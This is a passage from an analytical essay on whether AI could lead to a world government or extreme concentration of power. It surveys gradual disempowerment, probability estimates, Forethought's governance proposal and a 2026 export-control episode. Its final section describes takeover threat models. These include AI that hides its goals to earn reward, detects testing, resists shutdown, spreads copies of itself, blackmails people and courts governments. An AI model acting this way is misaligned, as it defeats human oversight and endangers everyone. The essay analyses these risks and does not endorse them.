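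A similar loss of influence could happen without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly reliably only because they needed human participation to thrive. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would have less reason if it were funded by taxes on AI companies. *Tearing at the Seams* (Von Knebel, 2026) similarly treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that automation may end.

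These arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence for them yet. Surveillance technology has so far increased the demand for police at least as often as it has replaced them. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that when China filled Xinjiang with cameras and checkpoints, the region also advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in a single year. Officers had to staff the checkpoints and question the people the software flagged. AI agents could now do much of the office work, but questioning and arresting people on the street would require capable robots.

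Machines could also give a ruler obedience without legitimacy. Within a few generations, people might come to believe in the ruler's right to rule, as they did in many conquered provinces, especially if the ruler controlled the schools and every news source. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. A ruler with such systems might win over more people than past empires did, though changing someone's mind in a conversation is much easier than making a conquered nation loyal.

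### Keeping weapons from the weak

Wendt's other premise is that destructive weapons will spread to the weak. AI could make this more likely. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that AI could let small groups invent new biological weapons, which need far less equipment than nuclear ones.

But a state that already dominated the world would have strong reason to stop this and be much better able to. It could inspect any laboratory without asking a foreign government, shut down open models and keep the best AI for itself. In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) suggests that AI could watch individuals and even small physical changes closely enough to catch dangerous work early. Philosophers since Hobbes have pointed out that a government that can arrest individuals need not make war on whole communities. Straus hopes that such precise enforcement would allow people more freedom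 in everything else, but accepts that it could also produce extreme totalitarianism.

If this surveillance had gaps, the ruler would face the kind of growing danger that Wendt thinks will push great powers towards recognising others. It might respond by giving its subjects rights or just by watching them more closely. Governments have usually chosen closer surveillance after terrorist attacks, and AI would make it cheaper.

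Wendt could still be right that people will always want recognition, but they might have no means of getting it.

### Torges's estimate

Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, meaning that they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

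Torges gave each of several routes a probability range and added up the midpoints. Routes that involve a head of government make up over half the total. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, which Torges puts at 2 to 10 per cent, and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a company must first overcome its own government.

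The ranges come from Torges's intuitions and a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions. One input with a particularly large effect is the 70 per cent chance Torges gives to some country gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If that chance were 10 per cent, close to the upper limit of Delaney's estimate, and the probability of every route fell in proportion, the total would be about 3 per cent. That figure is slightly too low, because one route, a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, doesn't depend on one country dominating the rest.

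The 23 per cent also differs from the probability of a world state. It excludes a world government that answers to a large electorate and AI takeovers against everyone's wishes, but includes cases in which a small group sets the goals of the AI systems that run the world and then steps back. Still, a person who controlled the future and could not be removed would come close to Bostrom's singleton, so a careful forecaster evidently does not consider that outcome remote.

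### How the ruler could still fail

People have to build and install the machines before those machines can replace them. Engineers would still run the chip factories and power stations for some years, and officers would still command the units that robots were about to replace. They could foresee the result and might refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues want governments to use this period to agree rules for the legitimate use of AI, build those rules into the systems and give several institutions the means to resist a coup. The danger is greatest if AI improves so fast that the transition is over before anyone has organised.

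The people at the top might also turn on one another. The Mongols ruled the largest continuous land empire in history, and it broke up from within. After Möngke Khan died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the succession, and the empire split into four. A group of 25 rulers could do the same, particularly if each controlled some of the AI systems. But such a split might only replace one empire with several. AI could also make succession less of a problem, because a founder's machines could keep carrying out his instructions after he died.

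The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the University of Oxford and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argue in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026 that the cost of the race could weaken a leader before it became dominant. They write that empires seldom fall simply because a rival attacks. More often, empires run out of money, or lose the consent of their subjects or the loyalty of their elites. The longest-lasting empires relied on informal cooperation with local elites, while those that relied heavily on violence tended not to last.

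Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt conclude that a great power can have only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare. Their main example is Britain. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that it made Britain's older battleships obsolete. Germany could now compete on almost equal terms, and Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it was introducing old-age pensions. After 1945, with government debt at about 249 per cent of national output, it could not afford both a welfare state and an empire. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence.

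The economist Andrew Watt replied that such debts are a reason for concern but not a crushing burden on a country that issues the currency it owes, and that the real limit is how many people and materials the country can spare. This is a good point, and Britain's case was different partly because it owed a great deal in dollars. Debt would matter even less to a country that had already pulled ahead. If its economy grew at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year and it borrowed nothing more, a debt equal to its whole output would shrink to about 41 per cent of output in three years. Fiscal strain could therefore decide who wins the race, but it would probably not bring down a winner growing that fast.

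### A leader content not to rule

A dominant state might get most of what it wanted without governing anyone. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt point out that Britain's power in the nineteenth century came more from controlling coaling stations, sea routes, telegraph cables and finance than from its colonies, many of which were worth little. They think the United States and China could gain a similar hold over countries that depend on their chips and AI models, without conquering them, because they could cut off the supply. If robots made labour cheap, foreign workers would be worth even less to a conqueror than they were to Victorian Britain.

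But states that prefer influence sometimes end up ruling. The historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in 1953 that Victorian Britain annexed territory only where it could not use informal control. In 1882 Britain invaded Egypt after a nationalist movement there seemed to threaten the Suez Canal and the repayment of foreign loans. The last British troops did not leave until 1956.

An AI leader could follow the same path. It might want only to prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence, and start by inspecting foreign data centres. If a government refused to admit inspectors, the leader would have to give up its aim or overthrow that government. The leader could instead share control or accept binding limits on its power while it still needed other countries, but it might see little reason to if it expected to dominate them.

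### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a research project could come to govern the world without anyone having planned it. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it should follow, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If the AGI then sets off a large intelligence explosion, the project will soon be the only one with superintelligence. It might automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army and disarm the other powers without bloodshed. The board could then decide what happened to the world, including whether to give its power away.

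How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders. Forethought does not claim to know any of these. Other countries could also threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking, unless the project shared its model. An international project would be harder to stop this way, because its members could include the countries that make those parts.

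Given this possibility, Forethought tentatively recommends that governments rather than a company run the first project, and that several democracies share control of it. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The arrangement should be temporary, so that people can design a permanent one later with the help of better AI. Countries outside the project should get large benefits from AGI and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

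Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. If every person had one vote, a country could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The United States would be unlikely to agree to one vote per country, because about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as it would.

The proposal would leave most of humanity without a vote. Forethought argues that the United States would be even less willing to share power with every country. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Finally, it argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, while including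 everyone else adds only about one or two more. This way of counting is strange because it treats the next eight billion people as much less important than the first hundred million. The people left out would have good reason to regard the project as an empire, even if it were democratic internally.

The time limit could also be hard to enforce. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under an interim agreement in 1964. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes and accepted a limit of 40 per cent in the permanent agreement of 1971. But the other members could have built their own satellites if the talks had failed. The members of an AGI project would have similar bargaining power only if no single country could take the AI systems and carry on alone. If the host country had all the computers, the other members' votes might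 give them little influence when the interim agreement ran out.

### When a government moved against a company

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely possible developer to become a world government, because its own state has far more force, can watch what it is doing and can take it over. A partial test of this claim came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

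This gives Forethought's claim some support. The government acted quickly under powers it already had, and one of the world's leading AI companies obeyed. Police can reach a company's offices, staff and data centres. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that no company earns even 1 per cent of world output.

However, the government was acting against products the public could see. A company trying to seize power would use an unreleased model and might conceal what the model could do. Segal observes that knowledge of the newest systems' strengths and weaknesses is mostly inside the companies, so officials might learn of the danger late. A company with a strong commercial model is also easier to stop than one that already has a superintelligence.

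The same episode is less reassuring about governments. An administration that can withdraw a company's best models from everyone else could perhaps also keep them for its own use. The officials who restrain the company might then gain the sole access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Torges considers an alliance between a head of government and an AI company one of the most likely routes to rule by a few people. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies would have to check the government, because the company no longer could.

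### AI itself as the ruler

The ruler discussed so far is a person or an organisation that controls its AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that nobody may control it. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but they often can't tell why a system behaves well. It may share their goals, or it may have some other goal and behave well because that earns the reward. The two cases could look the same until the system had enough power to act differently. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes the cases harder to tell apart.

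An AI could become dangerous without being conscious or hating people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve when the AI has more resources and no one can switch it off. Rendall and colleagues compare this with realist theories in which states seek power whatever else they want, because they cannot rely on anyone to protect them. Humans and an advanced AI could also face a security dilemma. People might want to shut the AI down before it grew too strong, and the AI, expecting this, might act first.

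A superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to help it or steal information for blackmail. It could also exploit divisions between states. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that a superintelligence might send its code to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and offer to help them dominate the world. States that had spent years trying to balance against one another might each find such an offer hard to refuse.

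The likelihood of all this is disputed. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though not necessarily of superintelligence. There is already some evidence that some AI systems knowingly break rules. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident was far from a world takeover, but it makes it harder to assume that more capable systems will obey.

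A race for dominance increases the danger, because each side has less time for safety work and more reason to keep its problems secret. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would use a lead this way. Even if the government wanted to, it could slow down for at most three months if its lead were three months. A rapid intelligence explosion could put one country far ahead of all others, but it would also leave that country very little time to check what it had built.

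Straus thinks an AGI would probably set up a world government, both to stabilise the world and to protect itself. He expects the first AGI to stop any others from emerging. He argues partly that anything possible becomes inevitable given enough time, which is not true. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year and the chance halves every year after that, it will probably never happen. There might also be more than one such AI. If several companies reached superintelligence within weeks of one another, their systems might compete with no authority above them.

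A victorious AI might also have no reason to govern people. Governments keep their subjects alive and give them orders because they need taxes, workers and soldiers. A superintelligence that needed none of these might leave people alone, or might take the land and energy they live on for something else. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but there might be no world state with people as its members.
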